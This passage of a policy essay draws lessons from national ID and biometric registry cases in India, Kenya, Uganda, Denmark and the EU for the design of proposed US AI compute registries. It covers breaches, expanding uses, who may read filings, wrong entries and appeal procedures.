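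Checking a company's nationality is reasonable, but it is a poor substitute for checking who can log in. Pays was a Danish firm with lawful access to a Danish register. An AI registry also has a problem that ID systems did not, because the companies best able to host it are among those that must register. Amazon, Microsoft and Google all sell cloud services to governments and build AI models. If the Commerce Department put its register on Google's cloud, Larkfield's release date would be stored on a competitor's servers. The department could remove most of the risk by encrypting the files and keeping the keys itself.

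The independent verification organisations proposed in the FRONTIER and MONITOR Acts are suppliers too. One organisation might test models for six developers and hold detailed evidence about the weaknesses of all six. It would probably be smaller than any of its clients and easier to break into. Legislators who worry about a central government file should apply the same security rules to these organisations, since a few of them could hold more sensitive material than the government does.

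### Which registry fields are worth stealing

After the Danish breach, Egelund did not rule out giving people new CPR numbers, according to B.T.'s *Minister efter orientering* (2026). That would be expensive and disruptive, but a government can do it, and it can't replace people's fingerprints. However, a stolen fingerprint template is harder to exploit than a stolen security plan, which a thief can use immediately without needing a system to fool.

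| Record | Who could use it | What the owner can do after a theft |
|---|---|---|
| Fingerprint template | Impostors, for as long as the person lives | Almost nothing |
| National ID number | Fraudsters | Ask for a new number, if the state allows it |
| Data-centre address | Saboteurs, though it is often public already | Add guards |
| Compute figure and release date | Competitors, until the model is out | Change the schedule |
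| Cloud customer list | Competitors looking for clients, and fraudsters | Warn the customers |
| Security plan or list of weaknesses | Anyone who wants to break in | Fix the weaknesses, which can take months |
| Test results showing how to defeat a model's safeguards | Anyone who wants to misuse the model | Retrain the model or withdraw it |
| Model weights | Anyone with enough chips to run the model | Almost nothing |

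A competitor would want the compute figure, release date and customer list, while a hostile state would want the security plan, unfixed weaknesses and model weights. Drafters who rank fields only by commercial secrecy would put the release date near the top and might overlook the weaknesses, which have no market value to a law-abiding rival.

Fraud is the most likely use of the ordinary fields. Danish officials considered it the obvious use of the CPR data, and Latvia's computer emergency team gave a similar warning about the traffic agency's receipts. A company's registry entry would be just as useful to a fraudster. Someone who knew Larkfield's registration number, the amount of its last filing fee and the name of its compliance officer could send a convincing demand for payment, or a link to a fake filing portal that would collect the company's next report.

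Weights take longer to steal than the other records because the file is so large. Suppose Larkfield's model has a trillion parameters stored in one byte each, or one terabyte in total. At 100 megabits a second, an intruder would need about 22 hours to copy it, well within the two days the intruder spent in the chemical system. If the agency limited all outgoing traffic from the room to one megabit a second, the same theft would take about 93 days. At that speed, the vetting file of 506,191 people, at perhaps 100 bytes each, could still be copied in under seven minutes. An agency that has to hold weights can therefore use a slow connection to protect them, but this does almost nothing to protect names, plans and test results.

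### What the breaches did to the schemes

The Danish, Latvian and Indian schemes have all continued since their breaches. Egelund ordered a security review of the whole CPR system but left it running. Officials at the Latvian agency resigned while its offices and website stayed open. India's Supreme Court upheld the core of Aadhaar in the same year that the Tribune reported on cheap access to its records.

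Ministers can usually answer a breach by promising to repair the system, and a court asked whether the law permits a database may see little reason to close it during repairs. By the time a breach happens, banks and hospitals also depend on the records. The Kenyan judge in the Maisha card case found that stopping a working ID system hurts the people enrolled in it.

The risk of a breach had more effect in Mauritius, where it helped persuade the judges to reject the central fingerprint file even though no one had shown that any data had been stolen. The challenge came early enough that officials could delete the file and keep the cards working, whereas Denmark can't delete its population register.

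A developer whose filings leaked would have a weak claim under *Monsanto* or *Whalen*, but the statute could specify in advance what happens after a leak. Once an intrusion was confirmed, developers would not have to file security plans or test results until an outside auditor had passed the repaired system. Developers such as Larkfield would still have to register by filing a name and a compute figure. The suspension would give officials a reason to finish the repairs quickly.

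## Who may look at the records, and how uses expand

Most people who read government records have permission to, and governments tend to give permission to more people for more reasons over time. Lawyers call this function creep, the use of records for purposes beyond those the state collected them for, and it seldom involves a crime. If Larkfield filed a compute figure so that safety testers knew which models to examine, a tax inspector, an export-control officer and an intelligence analyst could each give a sensible reason to see it too.

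India is the best example of how uses expand. Its Supreme Court limited the use of Aadhaar in 2018, but the government has since restored some of the barred uses through statute and regulation.

### What the 2018 judgment allowed

In *Justice K. S. Puttaswamy (Retd.) v. Union of India* (2018), the Supreme Court of India voted four to one to uphold section 7 of the Aadhaar Act, which lets the government demand an Aadhaar number from anyone who claims a subsidy, benefit or service paid for from its Consolidated Fund. The majority limited this power to welfare benefits aimed at deprived groups, so officials could not ask for Aadhaar before paying a pension that a government employee had earned, or before admitting a child to school.

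The judges were also reassured that the Aadhaar authority learned little from each identity check, because the act barred it from recording the check's purpose.

Outside welfare, the majority narrowed the system in several ways. The government responded with an ordinance in March 2019, five months after the judgment, and Parliament turned it into an act that July.

| Use or rule | Majority's ruling in 2018 | Rule since then |
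|---|---|---|
| Companies checking identity under a contract | Unconstitutional | Clause deleted, but companies can apply for official approval |
| Linking every mobile number to Aadhaar | Quashed, because only a circular required it | Customers may choose Aadhaar, a passport or another listed document |
| Disclosure for national security on a joint secretary's order | Struck down; a higher officer should decide, preferably with a judicial officer | A secretary decides, with no judicial officer |
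| Disclosure by court order | Allowed if the person gets a hearing | Only a High Court judge can order it, and never for fingerprints or iris scans |
| The authority's logs of identity checks | Six months instead of five and a half years | Six months, plus anonymised archives for research |
| Criminal complaints | Individuals should be able to make them | Individuals can, for listed offences |

In most of these rows the government did about what the judges asked, and it did more than they asked on court orders. Indian Kanoon's *Section 27 in Aadhaar (Authentication and Offline Verification) Regulations, 2021* (2021) reproduces the log rule, which follows the ruling closely. The security rule follows only half of the ruling. The dispute since 2019 has mostly been about companies.

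### How companies got back in

The majority had struck out only the part of section 57 that covered companies and contracts. Parliament deleted the whole section but added a new route for identity checks. The Gazette of India's *The Aadhaar and Other Laws (Amendment) Act, 2019* (2019) allows the Aadhaar authority to let an organisation check identities if it meets privacy and security standards. A contract with the customer is no longer enough, because either another act of Parliament must let the organisation offer such checks or the central government must have prescribed the purpose "in the interest of State".

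Banks and phone companies got permission immediately because the same act amended the laws governing them. Their customers can use a passport instead, and no one can be refused service for lacking an Aadhaar number, according to PRS Legislative Research's *The Aadhaar and Other Laws (Amendment) Bill, 2019*.

Other companies had to wait for new rules on 31 January 2025. The Ministry of Electronics & IT's *Notification of Aadhaar Authentication for Good Governance* (2025) lists online shopping, travel, tourism, hotels and health care among the services that could benefit. A company applies to the ministry responsible for its field, the Aadhaar authority examines the application, and the electronics ministry approves it. The permitted purposes include innovation, the spread of knowledge and making residents' lives easier, and almost any business could probably claim at least one of them. A law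 firm's note, Mondaq's *Aadhaar Authentication for Private Entities*, welcomes the change but calls the approval criteria ambiguous and rather subjective. ThePrint's *Govt amends norms to restore Aadhaar verification process for private entities* (2025) presents the change as a return of access that companies had lost.

The government's reasons are respectable. In the Ministry of Electronics & IT's *Making Aadhaar people friendly* (2019), ministers argued that people would find it easier to open bank accounts, and that nobody would have to prove their identity with Aadhaar unless Parliament required it. They said the changes followed the Supreme Court's directions. In 2025 the ministry added that buyers and sellers would be able to trust each other more.

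The judgment gives that defence some support. The majority's first objection to section 57 was that a contract is not a law. There is now a law, with a consent requirement and fines of up to 10 million rupees. This seems a fairly strong answer for banks and phone companies, which Parliament named. It is weaker for the hotels and online shops, because officials choose the purposes. The majority also worried that companies would exploit people's biometric data commercially, and a ministry's approval doesn't remove that worry.

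S.G. Vombatkere, a retired army officer, and Bezwada Wilson, a human rights activist, challenged both the ordinance and the act. They argue that the new checks let the state and companies track people in real time, and that the fees companies pay turn personal information into merchandise. The Supreme Court agreed in November 2019 to hear the challenge to the act. Bar and Bench's *Supreme Court agrees to hear challenge to validity of Aadhaar Amendment Act* described the act as having effectively reversed the section 57 ruling. Supreme Court Observer's *Aadhaar Ordinance* still listed the case as pending in October 2025.

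Limits on how records are used may not last if officials can loosen them without a vote. India's Parliament passed the 2019 act, but the ministry made the 2025 rules itself, without a vote, under the phrase "in the interest of State". If the FRONTIER Act let the Under Secretary share filings for any purpose "in the national interest", later officials could expand their use in the same way.

### A fingerprint for cooking gas

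The newest Indian requirement extends a use that the judges had approved. Since 1 October 2026, a household has needed a biometric Aadhaar check on file to buy cooking gas at the regulated price, according to Prokerala's *Aadhaar authentication mandatory for subsidised LPG refills from Oct 1* (2026). People who refuse can still buy gas at the market price, but only in smaller cylinders and only if their local supplier has them. In September the market price was about 210 rupees higher for a standard cylinder's worth of gas, so a family that uses seven cylinders a year would pay about 1,470 rupees more.

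By 19 September, 89.9 per cent of 274 million household customers had completed the check (Moneycontrol Hindi's *LPG Subsidy* (2026)), and nearly 28 million had not.

The government wants to stop people from reselling household cylinders to businesses and from holding several connections. It also says that state-owned oil companies are losing money on every subsidised cylinder. These concerns became more urgent that spring, when war in West Asia made gas scarce. Moneylife's *Aadhaar eKYC for LPG* (2026), a hostile account, accepts that both kinds of abuse are real but is more sceptical of the savings. India's national auditor found in 2016 that 92 per cent of the savings the government credited to an earlier gas-subsidy reform had come from falling oil prices.

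The requirement arrived gradually. Moneylife reports that distributors had been threatening since 2024 to cut off customers who received no subsidy and so had no legal duty to complete the check. In March 2026 the petroleum ministry posted online that all household customers were "required" to complete it. *Govt Clarifies LPG Biometric Aadhaar Authentication Required Only for Unauthenticated Customers* (News On AIR, 2026) reported that the ministry soon clarified that this was not a new direction and that it wanted to encourage more people to complete the check. Within seven months of the March post, customers had to complete the check to get the ordinary household price.

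The rule may not fit the 2018 judgment, because a subsidy for most of the country's households is hard to describe as welfare aimed at a deprived group. Section 7 also covers only spending from the Consolidated Fund, but the ministry describes an "implicit" subsidy and losses that the oil companies bear. If the treasury doesn't reimburse the companies, a challenger could argue that section 7 doesn't apply.

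The uses of a compute registry could expand in a similar emergency. If a war cut off the supply of AI chips, a registry built to find large training runs would be the obvious tool for rationing chips. Officials could use Larkfield's records to decide that it should have fewer chip-hours. That might be the right policy, but Congress would not have debated it when it passed the registration law.

### Research in Taiwan, sales in Costa Rica

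Taiwan's public health insurer holds the medical claims of almost the whole population, and for years it passed copies to research databases. In 2012 a group of activists asked it to leave their records out. The insurer refused, and the case reached the Constitutional Court, which ruled in August 2022.

The judges upheld the provision of Taiwan's data-protection act that allowed public bodies and academics to use medical data for studies if the results could not identify anyone. But they objected that no statute set out how the insurer could store the data, send it elsewhere or let third parties use it. They also objected that patients had no way to withdraw from uses beyond the original one, and that no independent body supervised any of this. The court gave legislators three years to fix these gaps.

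Researchers would want access to an AI registry too, since reliable compute figures are scarce and policy depends on them. Taiwan's remedy of letting people withdraw their data would work less well here. Studies hardly change if a few thousand patients leave a database of 23 million, but a registry of forty developers would lose much of its value if Larkfield and two rivals withdrew. Removing the names wouldn't conceal developers' identities on so short a list either. Legislators would do better to specify in the statute which figures researchers may see, and when.

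Costa Rica's electoral tribunal keeps the civil registry and takes citizens' fingerprints so that they can vote. From 2015 it also ran a paid service that let banks and shops check customers' fingerprints against the registry. After a complaint in December 2020, the data-protection agency, Prodhab, decided in May 2026 that the tribunal could not sell biometric data without express permission in a statute, according to López in *Biometric Data and Informational Self-Determination*. The tribunal had relied on a clause that let it charge for electronic access to its information, but that clause also barred it from supplying confidential data.

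López supports the outcome but criticises part of the reasoning. Prodhab treated each check almost as if it were secret collection, although the customer stood at the counter and pressed a finger to the scanner. López thinks the stronger objection is that nobody told citizens applying for identity cards that banks would later be able to check their prints. Consent at the counter doesn't fix that omission. The same objection weakens the Indian government's argument that use is voluntary, since anyone who enrolled before 2019 had no reason to expect that a hotel might one day use the system.

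The decision comes from a regulator, so it carries less weight than a court's, and it left existing contracts unresolved. It matters to registry drafters mainly because a registry office might be tempted to sell confidential information. Several American proposals would charge developers fees, and insurers and investors would pay an underfunded office well for early warning of Larkfield's next release. A clause that allows the office to charge for copies should state that it does not permit the sale of confidential information.

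Prodhab also found that harmless-looking public fields can reveal private facts. The tribunal's website showed where each person voted, which gave away roughly where they lived.

### The register of company owners

The closest ruling on a business register came from the EU's Court of Justice in November 2022. Since 2018, an EU directive had required every member state to let anyone look up a company's real owners. The entries showed each owner's name, month and year of birth, nationality, country of residence and share of the business. The aim was to make it harder to launder money through shell companies.

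Two challenges came from Luxembourg. The owner of a property company, whom the court called WM, said that publicity would expose him and his family to fraud, blackmail and kidnapping. A company called Sovim wanted to keep its owner's details from the public. The judges ruled for both, accepting that fighting money laundering justifies serious interference with privacy but finding that public access went further than strictly necessary. Anyone with an internet connection could study an owner's wealth and investments, then copy the details and keep them indefinitely, even for reasons unrelated to money laundering.

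The Commission had explained that it opened the registers to everyone because the earlier test for access, "legitimate interest", was hard to define. The judges replied that this difficulty did not justify public access. They also rejected the argument from transparency, because citizens' right to see how public institutions work doesn't by itself entitle them to see who owns a private company.

Several countries closed their public registers within days. A 2024 EU directive then restored the legitimate-interest test and tried to define it. Journalists, academics and campaign groups that work on money laundering qualify, and so does someone about to do business with the company. A register normally has twelve working days to answer an applicant. It must also log who looks at the records. Owners can ask to see the log, but they learn only the occupation of a journalist or campaigner who looked,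 so that a criminal can't use a privacy right to find out which reporter is investigating.

The ruling protected the people behind the companies but did not affect ordinary company registers, which have long published the names of directors. In 2017 the same court had refused to give an Italian builder a general right to remove his name from such a register, even though he blamed an old bankruptcy entry for poor sales. The judges reasoned that people who deal with a limited company can claim only against its assets, so they need to know who represents it.

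An AI registry could therefore publish Larkfield's name in Europe with little risk, but publishing its main shareholders' home countries and birth dates would be much riskier. A European legislator who copied the FRONTIER Act's ownership field would have to keep the owners' names out of the public list or limit who could see them.

### Who else would read Larkfield's filing

A public list, a confidential filing and a record open to other agencies need different rules, but drafters often call all of them "registries".

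The *public list* is the least troublesome. It might hold a company's name, contact address and last filing date. Its main risk is that people will read too much into an entry. A petitioner raised a similar concern about Aadhaar in India's Supreme Court. Under the Aadhaar Act, the number is not proof of citizenship or domicile, but the petitioner said officials accept it as proof of address and date of birth when people register to vote. In June 2026 the judges asked the central and state governments to respond (The Pioneer's *SC seeks Centre, States’ response on Aadhaar as identity proof* (2026)).

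Larkfield would be tempted to put "registered with the US Commerce Department" on its website, and a hospital choosing a model might read that as a safety approval. US securities law has made it illegal since 1933 to tell investors that registering a share offering means the regulator has approved it. A registry statute could adopt the same rule in one sentence.

A *confidential filing* is one that only the registry office reads. Federal law protects such filings fairly well from public records requests. In *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019), a South Dakota newspaper asked the government how much each shop had received in food stamps. The US Supreme Court held that officials could withhold commercial information that its owner keeps private, at least where the government has promised to keep it private too. It rejected the newspaper's argument that the shops first had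 to show substantial competitive harm.

Confidentiality rules that bind an agency may not cover the copy a company keeps. In *St. Regis Paper Co. v. United States* (1961), the Federal Trade Commission wanted figures that a paper company had reported to the Census Bureau in confidence. The bureau could not hand them over, so the commission demanded the company's own file copy, and the Supreme Court allowed it. Congress extended the protection to companies' copies the next year. Any registry that leaves the filing with the developer and collects only a hash would need the same protection, because the developer's copy would be the only one.

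*Other agencies* are the audience that legislators are most likely to forget. Each would have its own use for the file.

| Reader | What it would want | What could follow for Larkfield |
|---|---|---|
| Tax authority | AI spending and chip rentals | An audit of its research tax credits |
| Immigration authority | Names of staff who can reach the weights | Checks on its engineers' visas |
| Intelligence agencies | Test results that show how to defeat safeguards | A weakness that officials exploit and never report |
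| Trade officials | Compute figures, foreign owners and customers | Export controls on the model |

American law generally allows this sharing. Under the Paperwork Reduction Act, an agency may share information it has collected with another agency unless some other law forbids it. The Privacy Act limits sharing somewhat, but it protects citizens and permanent residents, not companies. So if the registry statute doesn't address sharing, the agency that holds Larkfield's filing can pass it to other agencies.

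Even a strict statute may not stop an agency from sharing records for a new purpose. Tax returns have some of the strongest protection in American law, and for decades the Internal Revenue Service encouraged immigrants without legal status to file by assuring them that it would keep their details private. In April 2025 it agreed to share addresses with immigration officers, and that summer it handed over tens of thousands. A federal judge blocked further sharing in November 2025, but the agency had already shared the addresses of some people who had filed because of that assurance.

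The trade use in the table is a special case because it would require no sharing between agencies. The FRONTIER Act's Under Secretary would work in the Commerce Department, which also runs export controls, so a rule against giving filings to "other agencies" would not keep them from export control staff. The limit has to apply to the purpose of use, whichever office the reader works in. Congress may well decide that export control is a proper use of compute filings, since the two subjects overlap heavily. In that case, it should name that use so that developers know about it when they file.

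### The FRONTIER Act's readers

The July version of the FRONTIER Act contains all three kinds of access. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, large developers would appear on the public list and publish their safety frameworks and a redacted version of an annual independent audit. The very largest would also have to open unredacted records to an independent verification organisation at any time.

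Developers could redact their reports on new models to protect trade secrets, risk-prevention mechanisms, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. Each ground is reasonable, but together they cover nearly everything an informed reader would look for. Larkfield, for example, could redact both its description of how it stops its model from helping to make a weapon and its account of how well the method works, as risk-prevention mechanisms. Developers make the redactions themselves, and an outsider could not tell whether a blacked-out page hid dangerous instructions or embarrassing information.

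California's 2025 frontier AI law, SB 53, handles redaction better. A developer that redacts must describe what kind of material it removed and why, as far as it safely can, and must keep the full text for five years. Anyone who suspects abuse can then make a specific complaint, and an investigator can check the original. A federal drafter could go further and have the registry office compare a few redacted reports with the originals each year.

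State attorneys general could opt in to receive reports and could sue for penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day. The best argument for including them is that thirty state offices would notice if Larkfield's annual spring audit stopped arriving because of an exemption like the Corporate Transparency Act's.

Giving more offices access also creates more copies of the records. Suppose the 50 states and the District of Columbia all opted in, and each office had a 2 per cent risk of a breach each year. The chance of at least one breach a year would be about 64 per cent. A breach would be harmless if the offices held only audit reports that were already public, but it would matter a great deal if they held incident reports, which might describe how someone stole a model's weights through a hole the developer had not yet fixed. Each state also has its own public-records law, so a request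 that would fail at the federal level might succeed in a state. The summary does not make clear whether state offices would get the full incident reports, and the final text ought to settle this.

State officials might also use the reports for other purposes. An attorney general who received Larkfield's audit under the FRONTIER Act could find evidence in it for a consumer-protection case. There is a decent argument for allowing this, because a company shouldn't escape a lawsuit merely by disclosing its misconduct in a report. But if auditors' notes regularly led to lawsuits, developers would ask auditors to write vaguer ones. Congress could let states use the reports to enforce the act itself and require a subpoena for any other use.

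### Safeguards, and what secrecy costs

Judges who approved a compulsory record usually cited some combination of named purposes, access logs, deletion dates and independent supervision. These safeguards were chosen to protect individuals, and some of them work less well for a register of companies.

A named purpose is useful only if an official could cite it to refuse a request. An official could cite "selecting models for testing before release" to refuse a tax inspector's request, which plainly falls outside that purpose. India's "ease of living" purpose gives officials no such basis for refusal. A drafter can test a purpose clause by listing five requests the registry office should refuse and checking whether the clause would let the office refuse them.

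The Indian ruling applies to only one of two kinds of log, the kind that shows when and through which organisation a person used the system. Because the Aadhaar authority's logs showed this, the majority cut the time it could keep them to six months. If cloud providers had to check each customer with a registry, the registry could avoid building up similar records by giving Larkfield a signed certificate to show them. India has a comparable option called offline verification, in which the organisation doing the check never contacts the central database and may not keep the person's Aadhaar number. Bilkul Online's *UIDAI onboards 300 OVSEs strengthening Aadhaar offline verification* (2026) reported that 300 organisations had signed up by November 2026.

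A log of which officials opened Larkfield's file should last much longer, because misuse may take years to discover. Ideally Larkfield could read the log, as company owners can under the EU's 2024 directive, but only after a delay, since a developer that saw an investigator's name there could start hiding evidence. A delay of a year, which a judge could extend, would protect most investigations.

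*Deletion dates* make sense for personal details and security plans. Compute figures are better published after a delay, because deleting them would destroy the evidence needed to judge whether the registry had worked.

Taiwan's judges found that independent supervision was missing, and India's experience suggests why the operator can't be left to supervise itself. The Comptroller and Auditor General of India (2021), which was outside the Aadhaar authority and could publish its findings, criticised the authority for not verifying the infrastructure of the organisations it allowed to make identity checks. An inspector general in the Commerce Department could do similar work on an AI registry if the statute required a public report each year on who had opened the files and why.

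However, supervisors see only what they think to look for, and outsiders sometimes look elsewhere. Luxembourg's ownership register shows this. Before the judges closed it to the public, *Le Monde* copied all of it. The official site let users search by company but not by owner, so reporters built a database that allowed both. In February 2021 they and their partners published the OpenLux investigation, which linked companies on the register to organised crime groups. Under the 2024 rules, reporters can apply for access but may struggle to copy the whole register without knowing in advance what it contains.

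The court's ruling had a drawback, but it was justified because the register held the private details of millions of people. An AI register holds much less personal information. Secrecy there mostly protects companies' commercial plans, which become outdated, and security details, which the public doesn't need. It also protects officials, as members of Congress found when they had to write to the Commerce Department to ask for the evaluations behind its June export controls on two Anthropic models.

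Publishing records on a schedule would work better than choosing between an open and a closed registry. The office would list Larkfield's name publicly on the day it filed. It would publish the compute figure six months after the model's release, when competitors could do little with it. Researchers could then compare the figure with outside estimates and ask why a developer with a very large run had never been tested. The office would keep security plans confidential until it deleted them, and would delete personal details when the person left the job.

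## Wrong entries, refusals and appeals

An inaccurate record can do harm even when only authorized people see it, because they act on it. Officials, shopkeepers and clinic staff who relied on national ID systems have turned away millions of people entitled to food, medical care or citizenship papers. The harm from a wrong entry in an AI registry would be less severe, but a developer or researcher could lose access to chips. The American proposals differ widely in how they would let people contest an entry.

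### Fingerprints and rations in Jharkhand

The best measurement comes from Jharkhand, a poor state in eastern India where most families buy subsidised grain from ration shops. Some shopkeepers recorded sales that never happened and sold the grain elsewhere. From 2016 the state required a household member to pass an Aadhaar check, usually with a fingerprint, before collecting grain.

Three economists worked with the state to randomise the order in which areas got the readers. In ten districts with about 15 million beneficiaries, 87 of 132 sub-districts got them first and the other 45 served as a comparison. The researchers then surveyed households about what they had received. The readers alone did not reduce theft. The average household received about as much grain as before but spent roughly a sixth more time and money getting it. The value of grain received fell by about 10 per cent for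 the roughly one in four households that had no Aadhaar number linked to their ration card when the experiment began.

In 2017 the state began using the readers' records to calculate how much grain each shop should have left, and cut the next delivery by that amount. Theft fell sharply, but some shopkeepers passed part of the cut on to their customers. Over the whole reform, 1.5 to 2 million legitimate beneficiaries lost access at some point, according to *Identity Verification Standards in Welfare Programs* (Muralidharan, Niehaus and Sukhtankar, 2025).

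The economist Jean Drèze and co-authors complained in Ideas for India that summaries of the study made it seem there was experimental evidence that the fingerprint checks had reduced theft. Their complaint was fair, because the randomised comparison found no such reduction, and the later fall in theft coincided with a second reform that the state had not randomised. Their objection doesn't affect the finding about unlinked households.

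Between 2016 and 2018 Jharkhand also cancelled the ration cards of what it called ghost beneficiaries, people who existed only on paper. The same economists surveyed a sample and found that close to 88 per cent of the cancelled cards belonged to genuine households, The Wire reported.

### Kenyans on the refugee list

The Kenyan fingerprint software matched people correctly, but the records it matched them to listed Kenyan citizens as refugees. In 2007 the UN refugee agency began fingerprinting everyone in the Dadaab camps near the Somali border. Many Kenyan families of Somali ethnicity had registered there as refugees during droughts because the camps had food, schools and medical care. When the children grew up and applied for national ID cards, officials found their prints in the refugee database and rejected their applications. *Stateless at Home* (Okata, 2026) describes Amina Saida, whose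 parents took her to the camps when she was two. In 2022 a registrar told her that she was from Somalia, although she had brought her parents' Kenyan cards. According to Human Rights Watch (2025), people in her position could not open a bank account, get a driving licence or claim government benefits.

In *Haki na Sheria Initiative & 3 others v Attorney General* (2025), the Kenyan government argued that the families had caused the problem by lying. Justice John Onyiego of the High Court answered that hunger had driven them to it, and that nobody loses citizenship by birth that way. He gave the government 60 days to remove from the refugee list everyone its vetting committees had already cleared. Officials had delayed for years without explanation, which breached the constitutional right to prompt and reasoned administrative action. But he refused to declare the unvetted people citizens, since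 only the vetting process could establish that, and ordered the committees to resume vetting.

A court would probably treat a licensing office the same way. If the Commerce Department left Larkfield's application undecided for a year, a judge might order the department to decide, but would be very unlikely to rule that the model was safe.

The order has not solved the problem. In April 2026 the refugee commissioner told Okata that her department had cleared 14,000 people since 2019 and still had 26,000 left to clear, because security agencies had to take part to prevent fraud. Adan Gure had passed vetting in 2020 but still had no card, since clearing him in one database had not made another office issue it. Similarly, if a registry wrongly linked Larkfield to a sanctioned company and five cloud providers copied the link, correcting the registry would not correct the copies. The statute should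 require the office to notify everyone who received the wrong entry of the correction.

### Uganda's card as a condition of care

Ugandan campaigners challenged requirements to show a national ID card. In March 2021 the health ministry announced that people would need the card, known as Ndaga Muntu, for a Covid-19 vaccination. Two groups went to court, and the ministry dropped the rule before a judge decided. In April 2022 the same groups and a third sued to make the government accept other forms of identification for health care and a cash grant for older people, Biometric Update reported. Privacy International's *ISER & Others v Attorney General of Uganda & Another* cites campaigners' 2021 research estimating that up to a third of adults had no card. The groups were attempting something new, because exclusion had not yet been grounds for invalidating an ID system (OpenGlobalRights' *Human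 rights gateway or gatekeeper*).

The challengers lost on 10 June 2025. *The Ghost in the Machine*, a critical article on the site GlobalSouth.AI, reports that the High Court upheld the requirement and reasoned that Ndaga Muntu is not a "digital ID system" because it works mainly offline. If that account is accurate, the reasoning is weak, because a patient without a card gets no treatment whether or not the clinic is online.

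The card was still mandatory for important services in September 2026, when 10 million people remained unregistered. ISER, one of the groups that sued, says in its statement *Centre Human Rights in Uganda's Digital National Identification System* (2026) that correcting some errors can cost up to 200,000 shillings, enough for a person on the poverty line to live on for about 55 days. Corrections that need a lawyer and a notice in the official gazette can cost nearly five times as much.

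The authority had also printed 5.4 million cards that nobody had collected. Its director blamed the end of a large temporary workforce, The Independent (Kampala) reported in *Uganda* (2026). The 201 permanent staff who serve the public each had nearly 27,000 cards waiting. An AI licensing office could fall behind in the same way if Congress funded its launch and then cut its staff, leaving applicants no option but to wait.

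### How an AI registry could get it wrong

A cloud provider could match Larkfield to the wrong parent company, such as a firm in Macau with almost the same name. The November 2026 chip rule covers companies with a parent there, so the provider would have a strong reason to drop Larkfield and little reason to investigate. Larkfield might get an email saying only that the provider can't serve it. It could correct the mistake in an afternoon with an extract from a company register, but only if someone told it the reason for the refusal.

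A lawful researcher could fail a customer check because of how the check works. In April 2025, India's Supreme Court ruled on online identity checks that people with facial injuries or visual impairments could not pass because they required gestures such as blinking at a camera. The India Forum's *Rights in the Aadhaar Machine* explains that the court found violations of equality, dignity and autonomy. Among its remedies, the court required a way for a human official to overrule an automated rejection. The ruling concerned know-your-customer checks, which American officials proposed for cloud providers, so it applies to compute more directly than most ID cases do. Oxford Human Rights Hub's *Access Denied?* reads the ruling as making access to digital identification a question of equal citizenship, which is reasoning that a graduate student could rely on but Larkfield could not.

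Officials could also put a model in the wrong tier. The July text of the FRONTIER Act counts the original training run plus any later "substantial modification" towards its threshold of 10²⁶ operations. Suppose a small company takes a model that used 9 × 10²⁵ operations and trains it for another 2 × 10²⁵. If the extra training is substantial, the total is 1.1 × 10²⁶ and the company becomes a frontier developer; otherwise it has no obligations under the Act. Engineers could argue for weeks about whether the training was substantial, and an official who handles ordinary corrections could not resolve the dispute.

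When a contractor makes the mistake, suing the contractor may do little for the person refused. Kenyan and French groups sued IDEMIA, which supplied Kenya's ID system, under a 2017 French law on corporate responsibility. Agathis recounts in *DNA and GPS Coordinates, Please* that a court-ordered mediation led the company to revise its plan for preventing human-rights abuses. That may help future customers of IDEMIA, but it doesn't correct anyone's record. Someone wrongly rejected by a checking firm needs a right to make the cloud provider review the decision.

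### A hundred false alarms

Even a fairly accurate check can be wrong about most of the people it flags if few people should be flagged. Suppose a cloud provider has 10,000 customers, 10 of whom should be flagged, and its software flags 90 per cent of those 10 and 1 per cent of everyone else. That produces 9 correct flags and about 100 false ones, so only about 8 per cent of the flagged customers belong on the list. If the provider cut off everyone the software flagged, about 100 customers would lose access by mistake.

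The general formula uses *b* for the share of customers who should be flagged, *s* for the share of those the check catches, and *f* for the share of innocent customers it wrongly flags:

share of flags that are correct = *sb* / (*sb* + *f*(1 − *b*))

When *b* is tiny, most alarms are false unless *f* is also tiny. The rates here are invented, but changing them one at a time shows which repairs help.

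| Check | Correct flags | False alarms | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 10,000 customers | 9 | 100 | 8% |
| All 10,000, with a tenth of the false-alarm rate | 9 | 10 | 47% |
| Only the 200 largest customers, if all ten targets are among them | 9 | 2 | 83% |
| All 10,000, then a human review that passes on 90% of true cases and 5% of false ones | 8 | 5 | 62% |

The third row is a good argument for a compute threshold, which removes most innocent customers before the check begins. The threshold fails if the targets rent small amounts, as a developer splitting a run among several providers would.

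The last row assumes that the reviewer's mistakes are independent of the software's, but they often won't be. If both consult the same outdated list of Chinese subsidiaries, the reviewer will confirm the software's error. Errors also fall unevenly across the population. In Jharkhand they hit families with incomplete paperwork, and in Kenya they hit one ethnic group living near the camps. A compute check would probably wrongly flag foreign students, new companies and people with common names most often, and it would flag them again at the next provider.

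When a customer is flagged, the provider should first ask them for one more document. Doing this for 109 customers would take perhaps half a day each, or about 55 working days in all, which a large provider could easily spare. India's courts have moved in this direction. In June 2026 the Bombay High Court ordered the Aadhaar authority to give people written reasons for a rejection and to keep a mechanism for helping them, according to SupremeToday, a legal news service.

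Written reasons carry a risk when the customer is hiding something, because naming the subsidiary that gave it away would help it hide better next time. The provider can usually avoid this by saying that it could not confirm who owns the company and asking for proof, without explaining what raised the doubt.

### The procedures on offer

The most developed appeal procedure in the American bills is the one for emergency orders in the July version of the FRONTIER Act. The Commerce Secretary could use such an order to suspend or restrict a model's development, release or internal use if the model posed an "imminent catastrophic risk". The bill defines a catastrophic risk by its size (at least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in property damage, in one incident) and by its cause, such as help with a biological weapon or a model escaping its developer's control.

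An order would go through these steps, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan:

1. The Secretary makes a preliminary determination and issues a provisional order, which lasts up to 45 days. The developer gets notice and a chance to fix the problem first, unless the danger is too close.
2. A final order needs a written finding and expires after 90 days. The Secretary can renew it only with a fresh finding.
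3. Each order gives its basis, the restrictions, and the conditions for lifting it. The Secretary must lift it once the developer meets them or the risk passes.
4. The developer can ask for an expedited hearing, at which the Secretary has to justify the order.
5. It can then go to the federal district court in Washington and to the appeals court above it. Congress receives a copy of every order.

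This is a good procedure, and much better than anything the ID authorities offered. Its main gap is that the summary describes the hearing as expedited but gives no deadline. One provisional order and one final order could together stop Larkfield for 135 days, almost twice as long as its training run. Larkfield couldn't test the order by ignoring it, because the penalty is up to $10 million per violation per day, or $450 million over the first 45 days, and wilful violations are crimes. The hotelier in *Patel* won because he had no safe way to object before complying, so the hearing has to come soon enough to count as a safe way to object.

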